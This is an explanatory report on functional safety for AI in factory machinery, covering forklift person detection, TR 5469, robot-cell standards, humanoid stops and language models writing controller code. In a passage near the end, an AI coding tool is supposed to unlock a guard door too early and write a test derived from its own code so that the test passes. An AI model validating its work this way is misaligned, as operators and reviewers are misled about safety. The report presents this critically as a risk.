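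For conventional software, the standards require a disciplined development process instead of setting a failure rate. The process includes a written specification, reviews, and tests that engineers can trace back to each requirement. This is difficult to apply to a trained model. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition of the ISO/IEC document, explains that the training data largely replaces the specification, so nobody can trace a particular behaviour to a requirement. Engineers also cannot fix one weakness in isolation. If they add pictures of kneeling workers to the training data, the model may get worse at detecting people who carry boxes.

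A model that fails to detect a worker in a dark jacket has a systematic error, even though the misses may look random to the driver. Every copy of the model has the same weakness, so adding a second camera with the same model protects against a broken lens but does little to prevent these misses.

### How many encounters would prove the camera safe?

Suppose that someone is in the forklift's path ten times an hour, and treat every miss as a dangerous failure. To stay below one failure in a million hours, the camera must miss fewer than one person in ten million:

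10 encounters per hour × miss rate < 1/1,000,000 per hour, so miss rate < 1/10,000,000

A camera that detects 99.9% of people sounds good, but it would miss someone every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times too often.

The maker could try to prove the lower rate by testing. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5% when *p* is one in ten million, which gives:

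*n* ≥ ln(20) / *p* ≈ 3.0 × 10,000,000 = 30 million encounters

At ten encounters an hour, one truck would need three million hours, or about 340 years of continuous running. If the camera missed one person during the test, the requirement would rise to about 47 million encounters, or 540 years. The test would show only that the camera is at the weakest end of PL d, with none of the allowance left for the controller and brakes.

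The calculation shows how difficult the problem is, but no standard prescribes it as a test. The hourly figure in ISO 13849-1 describes hardware failures, and a maker can't obtain a performance level by counting a model's misses. A regulator or assessor could reasonably also ask for a miss rate, but would have to justify the target separately.

The calculation also assumes that a miss is equally likely in every encounter, but the camera may detect nearly everyone in a bright aisle and miss the same kneeling worker every time in a dim one. If one encounter in 10,000 happens in conditions where the model always misses the person, the overall miss rate is at least 1,000 times too high. A factory where those conditions are common will have a miss rate far above the average.

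Finally, successive video frames are not independent. If someone stands in front of the truck for three seconds, a camera recording 30 frames a second captures them in 90 frames. The jacket and lighting are the same in all of them and the posture is much the same, so the 90 frames are closer to one test than to 90. A supplier's 12 days of video would therefore not be sufficient proof, even though it contains more than 30 million frames.

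### Classes and levels in TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the main international attempt to connect AI with functional safety. As a technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements. Nemko Digital, part of a certification group, lists as a limitation that the report does not specify how AI corresponds to safety integrity levels. The report itself notes that some established functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

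TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes, according to how well engineers can justify its safety:

- **Class I:** existing functional safety standards are enough. A simple formula with parameters that engineers chose and understand could qualify.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but additional methods of design and testing can fill the gap.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods can fill the gap.

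One product can contain elements from several classes. In the forklift camera, the software libraries that carry out the calculations can be Class I, while the neural network is more likely to be Class II or III.

The report also describes how much the safety function depends on the AI. The forklift examples below are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Forklift example |
|---|---|---|
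| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make automated decisions | The model decides when to brake |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A model checks the brake sensors for signs of wear |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A model helps engineers design the braking logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot make automated decisions | A model helps engineers design a diagnostic display |
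| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | The model slows the truck early, so a separate safety scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model plans routes, and an independent system handles all braking for people |

Class I technology can follow existing standards at every level. Class II technology needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C. According to the report, there are no known adequate methods for Class III at those levels. At level D, any class is acceptable because a conventional system provides the safety. Level D is also the only level at which a system can keep learning after it goes into service.

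These levels reflect the three arrangements the report covers: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A maker who cannot justify its model at A1 can therefore change the truck's architecture so that the model falls under C or D, which for many products will be easier than improving the model.

The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this information into something an assessor can check. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it in three parts. Part 1 contains requirements for use alongside functional safety standards, according to DIN's project page *Artificial intelligence*. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance, including on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. Part 3, which contains application examples, was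 still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

TS 22440 will be published as a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard. Complying with it will not by itself give a presumption of conformity under EU law.

### Conventional safety around the model

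The simplest way to use an unproven model is to add a conventional limiter that the model cannot override. The forklift could carry a safety laser scanner, which measures distances and contains no learned model. The scanner stops the truck if anything enters a set zone in front of it, whatever the camera has detected.

The truck must travel slowly enough to stop within the scanner's zone. Suppose the system takes 0.3 seconds to react and the truck then slows by two metres per second every second. From three metres per second, it travels about 3.2 metres before it stops. From half that speed, it travels about one metre. If the zone is 1.5 metres deep, the safety controller must hold the truck to the lower speed.

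In this design the camera may only add caution, for example by slowing the truck when someone is still ten metres away. If the camera misses someone, the scanner can still stop the truck. But the factory's managers may soon want the truck to travel at three metres per second whenever the camera detects nobody. The camera's output would then determine when the truck may travel too fast for the scanner to stop it in time, which would put the model back inside the safety function at level A1.

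The limiter also removes much of the reason for buying the AI. A scanner cannot tell a person from a pallet, so the truck stops for both. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) propose AI-based detection because conventional measures often restrict autonomous machines too much. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, simple limits can make the AI behave just like the limiter. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) write that limiting an AI system, or switching to a traditional one at set thresholds, works for many applications but reduces what the AI can do.

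A less restrictive option is a monitor that switches to a conventional back-up when the model seems unreliable. The monitor might compare each image with the training data and limit the truck to walking pace if they differ too much. It has to react early, because a loaded truck cannot stop instantly and may shed its load if it brakes too hard. It also cannot simply rely on the model's confidence score, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence, as TR 5469 notes.

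A maker can also combine the camera with a different kind of sensor and have the machine brake if either detects a person. Suppose each misses one person in 10,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in 100 million encounters, which is ten times better than the target. But if just 1% of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the other sensor miss the person, the combined rate is about one in a million, ten times worse than the target.

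Testing each sensor separately is feasible. Showing a miss rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss, or 125 days of continuous running at ten encounters an hour. Showing by testing alone that the two sensors rarely fail together would still take 30 million encounters. The maker therefore needs a physical reason to expect the sensors to fail under different conditions, such as one depending on light and the other on sound.

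Using two models trained by different teams on different data is a weaker version of the same idea, because both models still depend on what a camera can see. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a set of slides on a draft of TR 5469, presents redundant models as the option for cases where no conventional back-up or safe limits are available.

Several products and projects already combine methods of detecting people. ELOKON's forklift system pairs an AI camera with radio tags, according to Automated Warehouse's *ELOKON launches ELOshieldAI to enhance industrial workplace safety*. Workers who wear a tag get both forms of protection, but a visitor without one has only the camera. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, a German research project on robots, adds conventional motion detection to an AI person detector. Motion detection suits a fixed camera better than one on a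 forklift, because the whole scene moves when the truck does. Every additional sensor that can stop the truck also adds false stops, and drivers or managers may look for a way to turn the sensor off.

### Testing a person detector

Since no maker can wait 340 years, TR 5469 recommends building the test data around the hazards. The maker first lists dangerous situations, such as a worker who steps out from behind a rack, and then checks four things:

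1. The data include every dangerous situation on the list.
2. They cover the reasonable variations of each one, such as different clothing, postures and lighting.
3. There are enough sufficiently diverse examples of each.
4. The model's answer stays the same when the image changes in ways that should not matter.

Rare but serious situations should appear more often in the test than in real life, in proportion to their risk. The results are then useful for measuring the model's weaknesses, but they do not directly give the miss rate in a real factory. Simulation can supply situations too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of a truck at full speed. The maker must show that the simulated images resemble what the real camera records, and must also test the finished truck in its real surroundings.

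One of the few published test procedures for AI person detection comes from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV). *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026), in force since February, covers cameras for construction and agricultural machines. A test person stands or kneels in at least 20 unobstructed positions around a stationary machine, and stands partly hidden in at least ten more. The tester repeats each trial with and without a high-visibility vest and helmet. The system must detect the person and give a warning within 300 milliseconds every time. It must not mistake a cylinder about the height of a kneeling person for a human, even when it is covered in high-visibility material.

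On a literal reading, the rules require at least 106 trials with a person. Even if these were independent, a perfect score would be only slightly stronger evidence than the 100 test entries at the robot cell, and the true miss rate could still be nearly 3%. The trials are also far from a random sample of working conditions. The machine does not move, there is no heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke, and the test person is between 1.50 and 1.90 metres tall. This is a sensible check for a system that warns a driver, and a camera that fails it has a serious problem. But passing is little evidence that the camera could brake a forklift without a driver's help.

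Manufacturers rarely publish miss rates that a buyer could compare, and research has not supplied them either. The Fraunhofer IKS version of Kurzidem and colleagues' paper outlines how a developer could build a dependable person detector, with examples from the institute's own work, but concludes that technical and legislative challenges still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical environments. The paper's development process comes from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles.

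IEC TS 62998-1, a standard on sensors that protect people, comes closer to what a buyer needs because it covers how dependably a sensor detects people and how its surroundings affect detection. A new version is in preparation, and iTeh Standards' *Varnost strojev* (2026), a sales page for the draft, describes requirements for both systematic capability and dependability. The new version would let a maker address detection and hardware reliability together, but a general sensor standard cannot replace rules on training data.

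### What recent certificates cover

In *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), Invanta announced NeuraSafe, a certified AI camera sensor that detects people near machinery and can stop the machine. The company said the sensor meets SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508, and called it the first certified camera sensor of its kind in the world. The announcement does not name the certifier or give a miss rate, so a buyer should ask for the certificate and the report behind it. SIL 1 is one level below what the forklift needs, though Invanta said it was working on higher levels.

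Conventional sensors have reached the necessary level. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) certifies ADAR, an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair, as PL d in Category 2 and "SIL 2 Capable" for detecting people, body parts or hazardous objects in a protective zone and putting the equipment into a safe state. This applies only to objects larger than the device's detection capability, so the buyer has to check that the limit suits the application. A sensor like this could be the forklift's second sensor if its range and the conditions on the truck allow it.

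A failure rate in a product announcement needs the same care. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported that a guarding system for robots without fences had obtained certification from the American testing company UL, with a rate of 1.73 dangerous failures per ten million hours. That rate, about one failure in 660 years, falls within PL d. Engineers calculate this kind of figure from hardware failures, so a buyer should not read it as the rate at which the system overlooks people.

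Other certificates with "AI" in the title cover something quite different:

- TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800 in August. It covers the management processes of a research centre at the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng, which is evidence of how the centre develops AI, not of how well any particular model performs.
- TÜV AUSTRIA certifies individual machine-learning applications for defined uses, so far only for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Its method includes statistical tests on independent data, which makes it more relevant to missed detections, but the certificate is not a performance level or a SIL.
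- LUIS, a German camera maker, says its AI camera passed the German accident insurers' tests in March 2025, before the current edition of the rules. This supports its use as a warning system.

None of these replaces the separate conformity assessment for safety components that use machine learning. The EU Machinery Regulation requires that assessment, as the testing company TÜV SÜD notes on PresseBox.

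### Drivers, records and retraining

A driver who can brake is a useful extra safeguard, but TR 5469 cautions that human supervision sometimes does not reduce risk enough and can even increase it. Its example is a driver who does not notice black ice and takes over from an automated car because the car seems to be driving too carefully. A forklift driver could make the same mistake by overriding the brakes when the camera has detected someone whom the load hides from the driver's view.

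The German test rules help the driver in two modest ways. It must be obvious when person detection has stopped working, and it must be impossible to switch off the audible warning while detection is active. The active software version must also be identifiable, so that an investigator can tell which model was running.

TR 5469 recommends that developers document the learning process, the relevance of the data, and the data sets they used for training and testing. It also suggests recording data in the field, where conditions allow, and adding reported incidents to future tests.

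A camera cannot log its own misses, but a conventional scanner can help find them. Whenever the scanner stops the truck and the camera has reported nobody, the system can save the images for someone to check. Most will show pallets, but some may show people the camera missed, and the maker needs these cases most.

With enough trucks, this could also provide the evidence a single truck could never supply. A fleet of 1,000 trucks, each running 4,000 hours a year with ten encounters an hour, would reach 30 million encounters in nine months, while the scanners protected people. The encounters would still have to be varied enough to represent the factories where the camera will be used.

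The evidence applies only as long as the model and its surroundings stay the same. TR 5469 gives an example in which a machine runs faster than the speed assumed in its model, so the old safety distance is too short even though the sensor readings look the same. The same would happen if a factory raised its forklifts' top speed. Similarly, a retrained model may miss people whom the old one detected. The count of 30 million starts again from zero unless the maker can show that the earlier results still hold.

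## Robot cells and humanoid robots

The usual engineering guide for a robot cell is ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a new edition in February 2025, the first since 2011. Part 1 is for companies that make robot arms, and Part 2 is for integrators. ISO (2025) treats the arms as partly completed machinery.

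### Requirements for robot makers and integrators

Part 1 now sorts robots into two classes, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026), which compares the two editions. A Class I robot has a moving arm that weighs at most 10 kilograms, exerts no more than 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. Its safety functions need only performance level b. Any robot that exceeds one of these limits, such as an arm that lifts castings, is Class II and needs level d, which the 2011 edition required of all robots.

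The robot maker must also assess cyber threats and give the integrator detailed data on each safety function, such as its performance level and response time. If the robot cannot limit its own stopping time or distance, the maker must measure both at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum speed, load and reach.

Part 2 applies to the whole "robot application", including the robot, the workpieces and the task program, so ISO (2025) no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". An arm may be safe to work beside until it picks up a casting with a sharp edge, so only the application can be collaborative. The integrator's risk assessment must cover 22 kinds of task, up from ten, including software integration and disposal. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, some of the new text, such as the requirements on lifting, only spells out what careful readers already understood.

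If the cell relies on keeping its distance from people, the instruction handbook must now also state the stopping distances and how many people the system allows for. Employers therefore receive some of the safety data that the Machinery Regulation lets a manufacturer keep in its technical file.

Neither part has a heading on AI, and neither foreword lists AI among the main changes. Part 2 mentions vision systems as an example of equipment that supports a gripper. It also requires checksums, which show whether someone has altered the settings of a safety function. The checksums, like the draft EN 50742, do not make the floor camera's model more reliable, so the integrator still needs methods for learned safety functions, such as those in TR 5469.

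The European edition is not yet aligned with the new Machinery Regulation either. An annex to BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), the British printing of that edition, matches the standard's clauses to the essential requirements of the old Machinery Directive, so the standard needs a new citation under the Regulation.

### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting is one way for people and robots to share a space. The robot may touch someone, but not hard enough to injure them. Part 2 distinguishes transient contact, a blow the person can recoil from, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps a body part against something. The integrator must measure the forces and pressures of both, and can reduce them by rounding edges, adding padding or slowing the arm.

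A simple model shows why speed matters. If the body part behaves like a spring, the energy of the collision compresses it until the two stop moving towards each other:

½ × μ × v² = F² / (2k), so F = v × √(μ × k)

Here *v* is the impact speed, *F* the peak force, *k* the stiffness of the body part, and *μ* a combined mass that depends on both the robot arm and the body part. With an illustrative combined mass of 0.5 kilograms and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, the force is about 97 newtons at half a metre per second and twice that at one metre per second.

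The pressure on a person depends on the shape of what touches them. A force of 97 newtons spread over two square centimetres gives about 48 newtons per square centimetre, but the same force through an edge with a tenth of that area gives ten times the pressure.

This method works well with an unreliable gripper model, provided that a conventional safety controller enforces the limits on speed and force. The model may take a second to find a casting, or find the wrong one, without making a collision more forceful. But the model also chooses the grip, which determines which edge of the casting sticks out. The integrator therefore has to test the worst grip the model could choose, or restrict the model to tested grips.

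### Keeping a monitored distance

An arm that moves heavy castings quickly will usually exceed any tolerable contact force if it hits someone. It can instead use speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track the distance to the nearest person and the robot slows or stops before contact. Part 2's annex on separation distance is binding, but its annex on contact limits is only informative.

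*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the formula from ISO/TS 15066, the specification that ISO has now largely merged into Part 2:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- *v_h* and *v_r* are the speeds at which the person and the robot approach each other.
- *T_r* is the time the system takes to react, and *T_s* the time the robot then takes to stop.
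- *S_s* is the distance the robot travels while braking.
- *C* allows for how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor's boundary before detection.
- *Z_d* and *Z_r* allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot cell at 1.6 metres per second, the arm approaches at one metre per second, and the system needs 0.2 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop. The arm slows at a constant rate, and the last three terms add up to 0.2 metres. The second column of results includes an extra 0.2 seconds for inference, the time a vision model takes to process an image.

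| Part of the distance | Without the delay | With 0.2 s of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 0.80 m | 1.12 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Reach and measurement errors | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Total** | **1.35 m** | **1.87 m** |

The delay adds 0.32 metres to the required separation distance for the person's movement and another 0.20 metres for the robot's. Each extra second of reaction time adds the distance the two can cover together in that second, here 2.6 metres. A large model that needs a second to interpret a scene would require more clear floor than many cells have.

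The integrator also has to use the longest possible delay, not the average. If a model usually produces its output in 50 milliseconds but sometimes takes 400, the distance must allow for 400. A watchdog timer, which stops the arm when no output arrives in time, can cap the delay, but a tight cap will cause more false stops.

Sensors also add delays. The experiment in *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumed a controller reaction time of 0.08 seconds, but its perception updated ten times a second, so the wait for the next update can reach 0.1 seconds, longer than the assumed reaction time. The calculation also assumed that people approach at 0.8 metres per second, because the workspace was small. At normal walking speed, the part of the distance that allows for the person's movement would roughly double, from 18 to 37 centimetres.

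A distance between a robot and a person that was correct at installation can later become too short. In a worked example in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), 60 milliseconds of extra reaction time adds 0.156 metres, greater sensor uncertainty adds 0.10 metres, and weaker braking adds 0.70 metres. The required distance rises from about 1.90 to 2.86 metres, so a robot two metres from a person is no longer far enough away. An employer who tests only the camera would miss the weaker braking, which causes most of the increase.

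Slow models are much easier to use outside the safety path. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm runs at full speed when the warning field is clear, slows steadily as a person comes closer, and stops when they reach the protective field. A separate camera system records where people spend their time, proposes new zone settings, and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and use of space. That analysis can take an hour without affecting safety, but a competent person should check each proposal against the formula before anyone loads it into the scanner.

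Another approach puts the distance limit into the robot's motion controller. The controller in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) predicts how close the robot and the person would come before the robot could stop, and limits the robot's motion accordingly. The prediction still depends on knowing where the person is now, so a slow detector remains a problem.

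### The dispute over physical guards

ISO 10218 relies on ISO 12100 for the general method of risk assessment. In April 2026, France criticised the draft revision of ISO 12100 because it would allow alternatives to physical guards where guards are not practical. According to the European Commission's draft minutes, some participants defended such alternatives, while others stressed the safety objectives for moving parts in section 1.3.8 of the Machinery Regulation.

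Section 1.3.8 partly supports both sides. For transmission parts, such as gears and drive belts, it allows only fixed guards or interlocked guards, which stop the machine when someone opens them. For moving parts that do the machine's work, it also allows protective devices, such as light curtains and scanners. France's objection is therefore strongest for transmission parts, where a general exception for impractical guards would contradict the text. A robot arm that handles castings is a part that does the machine's work, so the section does not rule out a cell without a fence.

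The annex to BSI's edition makes the same distinction. It lists the clause on collaborative applications as a way to meet the old Directive's rule on working parts, but not its rule on transmission parts.

The other side is right that a fence can make some jobs impossible. But "not practical" is a loose test, and a manufacturer under pressure to save floor space may often decide that guards are impractical. The draft would need to limit the exception to cases where the law already accepts an alternative to a guard.

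Participants at the meeting wanted the draft brought closer to the Regulation, but the minutes record no agreed wording. The revision of ISO 12100 will not automatically change the rules for robot cells, because ISO 10218 refers specifically to the 2010 edition.

### When stopping makes the robot fall

A robot arm bolted to the floor is usually safest with its power off and its brakes on. A humanoid robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its balance, so cutting its power mid-stride makes it fall. IEEE (2025), an international engineering association, notes that most robot standards assume a fixed or statically stable machine.

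Section 1.2.4.3 of the Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. These aims may conflict for a humanoid. ISO 13850, the standard on emergency stops, accepts only stops that end with the power off, although the section does not require a power cut. A humanoid could crouch into a stable position before the power goes off, but it might hit someone while doing so.

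Section 1.3.1 requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over in use, and to be anchored if their shape does not make them stable, but a humanoid cannot walk if it is anchored. A manufacturer could argue that active balance is a form of stability. However, the robot loses active balance if its battery fails, and section 1.2.6 does not allow a power failure to lead to a dangerous situation. The most convincing solution at present is to keep people out of reach of a fall. A robot 1.7 metres tall can hit someone at least 1.7 metres away when it falls.

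In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and two colleagues at Siemens tested how far conventional safety equipment can help. They put a small Unitree G1 humanoid in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres, where it moved a one-inch cube between two stations. A conveyor partly enclosed the space, and a light curtain guarded the open side. When someone crossed the light curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to halt and stay standing. The robot could move again only after a manual reset.

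The researchers could assess the curtain and the safety controller by established methods, but not the robot's response. In the Siemens reference system used for comparison, two switches cut the power, with about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. The humanoid had no such switches and relied on balancing software running on a computer without a safety rating. Nobody has established a failure rate for that combination.

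The robot was also slow to stop. The curtain reacted in 11 milliseconds, but the robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to a standstill. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step, and stopping too abruptly can itself make it fall.

Ding and colleagues give a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds. This appears to assume the typical wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds, although their watchdog allows up to 192 milliseconds. With the longer delay, the listed maximums add up to about 1.27 seconds, in which a person walks two metres. Even in 1.1 seconds, a person walks 1.76 metres, which is more than the width of the workspace, and the robot may also be walking towards the person.

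The researchers also interrupted communication with the robot in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot stopped within 1.3 seconds without falling. This is encouraging, but with so few trials, the true rate of falls could still be as high as about one in five stops, at 95% confidence. Ding and colleagues call their work a feasibility study and do not claim that the complete system meets any performance level.

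The balancing software may also bring a humanoid under the rules on machine learning. If a safe stop depends on a learned controller, that controller helps perform a safety function, and a notified body may have to assess it. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* that most humanoids' learned controllers stay fixed after deployment, so the dispute over the term "self-evolving" matters here too. For robots that keep learning, they propose checking every update before the robot adopts it, under human oversight. They found that existing systems do not explicitly prevent an update from weakening a safety-critical ability, so a robot that learns a better way to lift a box could become worse at staying upright.

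### A standard for self-balancing robots

ISO is writing a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. According to the ISO proposal, no existing standard covers them because the one for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of mobility, and the one for service robots does not apply to industry. The new standard will cover any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay balanced, whether it has legs or wheels.

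By June 2026 the text had reached the committee draft stage, at which national standards bodies comment on it. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the drafting. That timetable suggests publication in mid-2028, around when the new AI requirements for machinery are due. A DIN project page shows that work on a European version started in January 2026.

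The draft, Part 1 of the standard, covers only the robot. A separate Part 2 will set the rules for integrating it into a workplace. Part 1 also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so it would not cover a humanoid that someone steers remotely throughout a trial, even though that robot could fall just as hard as one that Part 1 covers.

### Humanoids in factories

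Companies are already using humanoid robots, before the standard is finished. Figure AI, an American manufacturer, reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Agility Robotics, also American, has used its Digit robot to move containers in a Georgia warehouse, in a work area separated from people. This separation avoids the hardest problem, because the robot can fall without hitting anyone. But it also gives up much of the advantage of a human shape, which is meant to let the robot work in spaces built for people.

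In the EU, calling a deployment a pilot does not exempt it from the law. The Machinery Regulation excludes machines specially designed for research and temporarily used in laboratories, but this exclusion does not cover machines on a production line. A company may show a non-compliant humanoid at a trade fair if a sign states that it does not comply and is not yet for sale, but the company must still protect people during demonstrations.

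Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California in November 2025. He alleges that Figure dismissed him that September, days after he made his most direct written complaints about safety. According to the lawsuit, he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and a malfunctioning robot had already cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that the company gutted a safety plan after presenting it to investors. Figure responded that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court.

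The case depends on why Figure dismissed Gruendel, so a court could decide it without ruling on whether the robots were safe. An employer considering a humanoid would learn more about its safety from measured contact forces, stopping times and a record of every fall than from the lawsuit, and can make the purchase conditional on receiving them.

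## General-purpose AI that advises operators or writes control code

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can perform many tasks, including some that its maker never planned for. Suppose the metalworking company subscribes to one language model and uses it in three ways on a milling machine:

- A technician asks it how to replace a leaking hydraulic seal.
- An engineer has it write code for the machine's programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that reads the sensors and switches the motors and valves.
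- It works as an agent, meaning software that takes actions itself, and changes the machine's set-points, the target values for things like spindle speed.

The law treats these uses differently, even though the model is the same. The table covers a company that bought the model separately from its metal-milling machine, a type of machine that Annex I of the Machinery Regulation does not list.

| Use | Safety component under the AI Act? | High-risk? | Part of the control system? | Who documents it? |
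|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the technician | No | No | No | The employer, in its risk assessment |
| Writes controller code | No, it is a development tool | No | Only the finished code | Whoever builds or modifies the machine |
| Changes set-points | Possibly, if its errors could injure someone | Probably not | Probably | The employer that connected it, or the machine's manufacturer if it supplied the agent |

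### Answering a maintenance question

A technician asks an AI assistant whether switching off the pump is enough before loosening the seal, and the assistant says yes. But the machine has an accumulator, a vessel that stores oil under pressure. When the technician loosens the fitting, oil sprays out and injures them. The assistant never sent a signal to the machine, but its answer led to the injury.

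The assistant is not a safety component of the milling machine, because its supplier never intended it to be part of a milling machine. That could change if the machine's manufacturer built the assistant into the control panel. The European Union's 2026 amendment excludes user assistance from the definition of a safety component only if the system is used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of that assistance, and explaining how to release stored pressure is clearly related to safety. The built-in assistant would still not be high-risk in this milling machine, because the machine needs no outside assessment, but it might be high-risk in a manually loaded press.

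The employer must consider wrong answers in its own risk assessment, whoever supplied the assistant. It could test the assistant on 300 varied questions about dangerous jobs. If none of the answers is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, workers who asked 20 such questions a day would get one dangerous answer every five days on average. The employer should also ask each question several times, because language models usually have some built-in randomness and can give different answers to the same question.

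Nine cybersecurity agencies from seven countries advise against relying on such answers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American agency CISA wrote with the other eight, is voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure, but most of it suits factories too. It concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can produce plausible but false information. It also recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as sensor readings. The technician could use the assistant to find the accumulator, but should check a pressure gauge before loosening anything.

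Other maintenance tools predict failures from sensor data. According to CISA, these usually rely on specialised predictive models, while companies use language models mostly on their business networks. CISA's worked example is a fictional tool meant to warn of generator failures 30 days in advance and reduce downtime by 25%. The only risk the example lists is replacing parts too early. For a brake or a lifting chain, missing a failure would be much worse than replacing the part too early.

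False alarms matter too, because they lead people to ignore the tool. Suppose a plant has 1,000 bearings, and ten will fail within a month. A tool that catches nine of the ten but also flags 5% of the healthy ones will produce about 50 false alarms, so only about 15% of its alerts will be correct. CISA therefore advises operators to compare false alarms with how often real faults occur, a comparison that a supplier's headline accuracy figure can easily hide.

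### Writing code for the controller

Siemens, a German maker of industrial controllers, sells several AI tools for programming them. Its *Engineering Copilot TIA* describes an assistant inside TIA Portal, the company's programming software. Engineers describe a function in ordinary language, and the assistant generates what Siemens calls "production-ready code". It also explains code from older machines. The steelmaker thyssenkrupp planned to introduce a Siemens assistant at its sites worldwide from 2025, according to All About Industries.

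The Eigen Engineering Agent, a newer product launched in April 2026, does more of the work itself. Motion and Mechatronics describes it as planning, carrying out and validating whole engineering tasks. Siemens reports pilots with more than 100 companies in 19 countries and says the agent checks and revises its own work before an engineer reviews it. It also claims the agent completes tasks two to five times faster than manual methods, with up to 80% higher "solution quality". But Siemens gives no error rate and does not explain how it measured quality, so a machine builder cannot use these figures in a risk assessment.

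The model that writes the code is a development tool, like those at levels B1 and B2 of TR 5469. Only the finished code goes into the machine. That code is fixed and readable, so it is not "self-evolving" and does not need a notified body just because a model wrote it. The manufacturer is as responsible for it as for code an employee wrote.

Suppose a milling machine's spindle takes eight seconds to stop, and the control code keeps the guard door locked for ten. An engineer asks an AI tool to shorten the production cycle, and the new code unlocks the door after six seconds. The code runs without error messages, but an operator can now reach a cutter that is still turning.

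A test might not catch this mistake. *Engineering Copilot TIA* (Isoketo, 2026), a set of Siemens slides, advertises that the assistant can create code, tests and documentation "within seconds". If the assistant derives a test from its own code, the test may only check that the door unlocks after six seconds, and it will pass. The engineer should base the test on the spindle's measured stopping time. Any agent that checks its own work could have the same weakness, because it may repeat a wrong assumption in the check.

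The door lock is a safety function, so its code must also go through the usual specification, review and traceable tests. This is easier for generated code than for a neural network, because an engineer can read each line and match it to a requirement. A simple precaution is to give the tool access only to the ordinary production program and keep the safety program separate.

Writing code faster also changes how engineers spend their time. If a program used to take ten hours to write and two to review, a tool that makes the writing five times faster cuts the total from twelve hours to four. Review then takes up half the total, and a manager who wants further savings will be tempted to cut it. But review may need more time than before, because the engineer did not write the code and may not know why it works as it does.

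Annex IV of the Machinery Regulation does not require manufacturers to state in the technical file who or what wrote the safety-related software. A careful manufacturer would still record the AI tool's version, the engineer's request and the reviewer's name. If the tool later turns out to make a particular mistake, the manufacturer can use these records to find the machines that may contain it.

### Changing set-points

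The agent might monitor vibration and tool wear, then adjust the spindle speed to finish each part sooner. Its output now goes straight to the controller, so the agent is hard to argue out of the control system. A manufacturer that supplies the agent must therefore design the machine to prevent hazardous changes to its settings.

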